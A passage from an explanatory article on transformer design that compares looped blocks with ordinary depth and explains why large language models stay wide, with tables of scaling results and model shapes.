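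| Passes through the block | Parameters relative to an ordinary model of the same width | Increase in loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 61% | 0.03 to 0.06 |
| 4 | 41% | 0.05 to 0.08 |
| 8 | 31% | 0.09 to 0.12 |

Schwethelm and colleagues estimated from 116 training runs that running a block $r$ times is worth about $r^{0.46}$ different blocks. Four passes are therefore worth about 1.9 blocks, although they take as much compute as four. For example, a looped model with 410 million parameters and four passes performs like an ordinary model with 580 million, but takes as much compute to train as one with 1 billion.

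The exponent depends on how the model is designed and trained. Hyper-connections between passes raised it from 0.45 to 0.65 on a smaller set of runs, though the ordinary model in that comparison had no hyper-connections. Training only on the last few passes, a common shortcut, lowered it to 0.38.

Looping looks better when the number of parameters is fixed. In *Parcae*, Prairie, Novack and colleagues (2026) trained looped models with 140 and 370 million parameters and varied how they split a fixed compute budget between passes and training text. As the budget grew, the best split used more of both. Adding passes after training also helped, but the benefit leveled off.

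There is some evidence that reasoning tasks favor loops more than ordinary text does, as one might expect. Schwethelm and colleagues report that in earlier comparisons at equal compute, looped models had a higher loss and remembered fewer facts than ordinary models, but matched or beat them on reasoning tests. Their own experiments found no consistent difference on math problems. The theorem about following pointers with a single looped layer covers a task that repeats one operation, whereas much of language modeling may need different operations or more stored information.

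### Why large models are still wide

Layers have to run one after another, so a wider, shallower model tends to run faster than a deeper, narrower one with the same number of parameters. The deeper model also splits its work into smaller matrix multiplications, which use the hardware less efficiently. In *DepthBench*, computing time therefore rose faster with depth than the number of operations did.

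Deep models also need more memory while they generate text. Each layer stores keys and values for every earlier token, so this memory grows with width times depth, whereas the parameter count grows with width squared times depth. Going from 16 layers of width 1,216 to 70 layers of width 640 multiplies the memory by 2.3 with almost the same parameter count.

Training time also grows with depth. For the humanoid in the maze with a wall, Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues report 3.2 hours with four layers, 17.3 with 64 and 134 with 1,024. The extra time can still be worthwhile, because on seven of their ten tasks the 64-layer agent passed the final score of a strong shallow method in less time than that method took.

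The shapes of several well-known language models have stayed within a fairly narrow range:

| Model | Weights public | Layers | Width | Width per layer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3 175B (2020) | No | 96 | 12,288 | 128 |
| PaLM 540B (2022) | No | 118 | 18,432 | 156 |
| Mistral 7B (2023) | Yes | 32 | 4,096 | 128 |
| Llama 3 70B (2024) | Yes | 80 | 8,192 | 102 |

Width and depth grow roughly in proportion here, as Liu and colleagues' formula predicts, although developers may simply have copied shapes that worked. Fahim and Karim calculate that GPT-3 should have only about 23 layers. But their formula comes from models no wider than 1,536 and doesn't fit their larger ones. It gives about 19 layers at width 2,432, but their best 3-billion-parameter model has that width and 40 layers.

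These models all use a single running signal, and the best balance of depth and width may depend on how layers connect. Wang, Huang and colleagues report that the newer open-weight models Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 use designs related to attention residuals and hyper-connections. In *DepthBench*, the restricted versions of those designs did best at moderate depths, while the full versions kept improving as depth increased but needed more memory or computing time.
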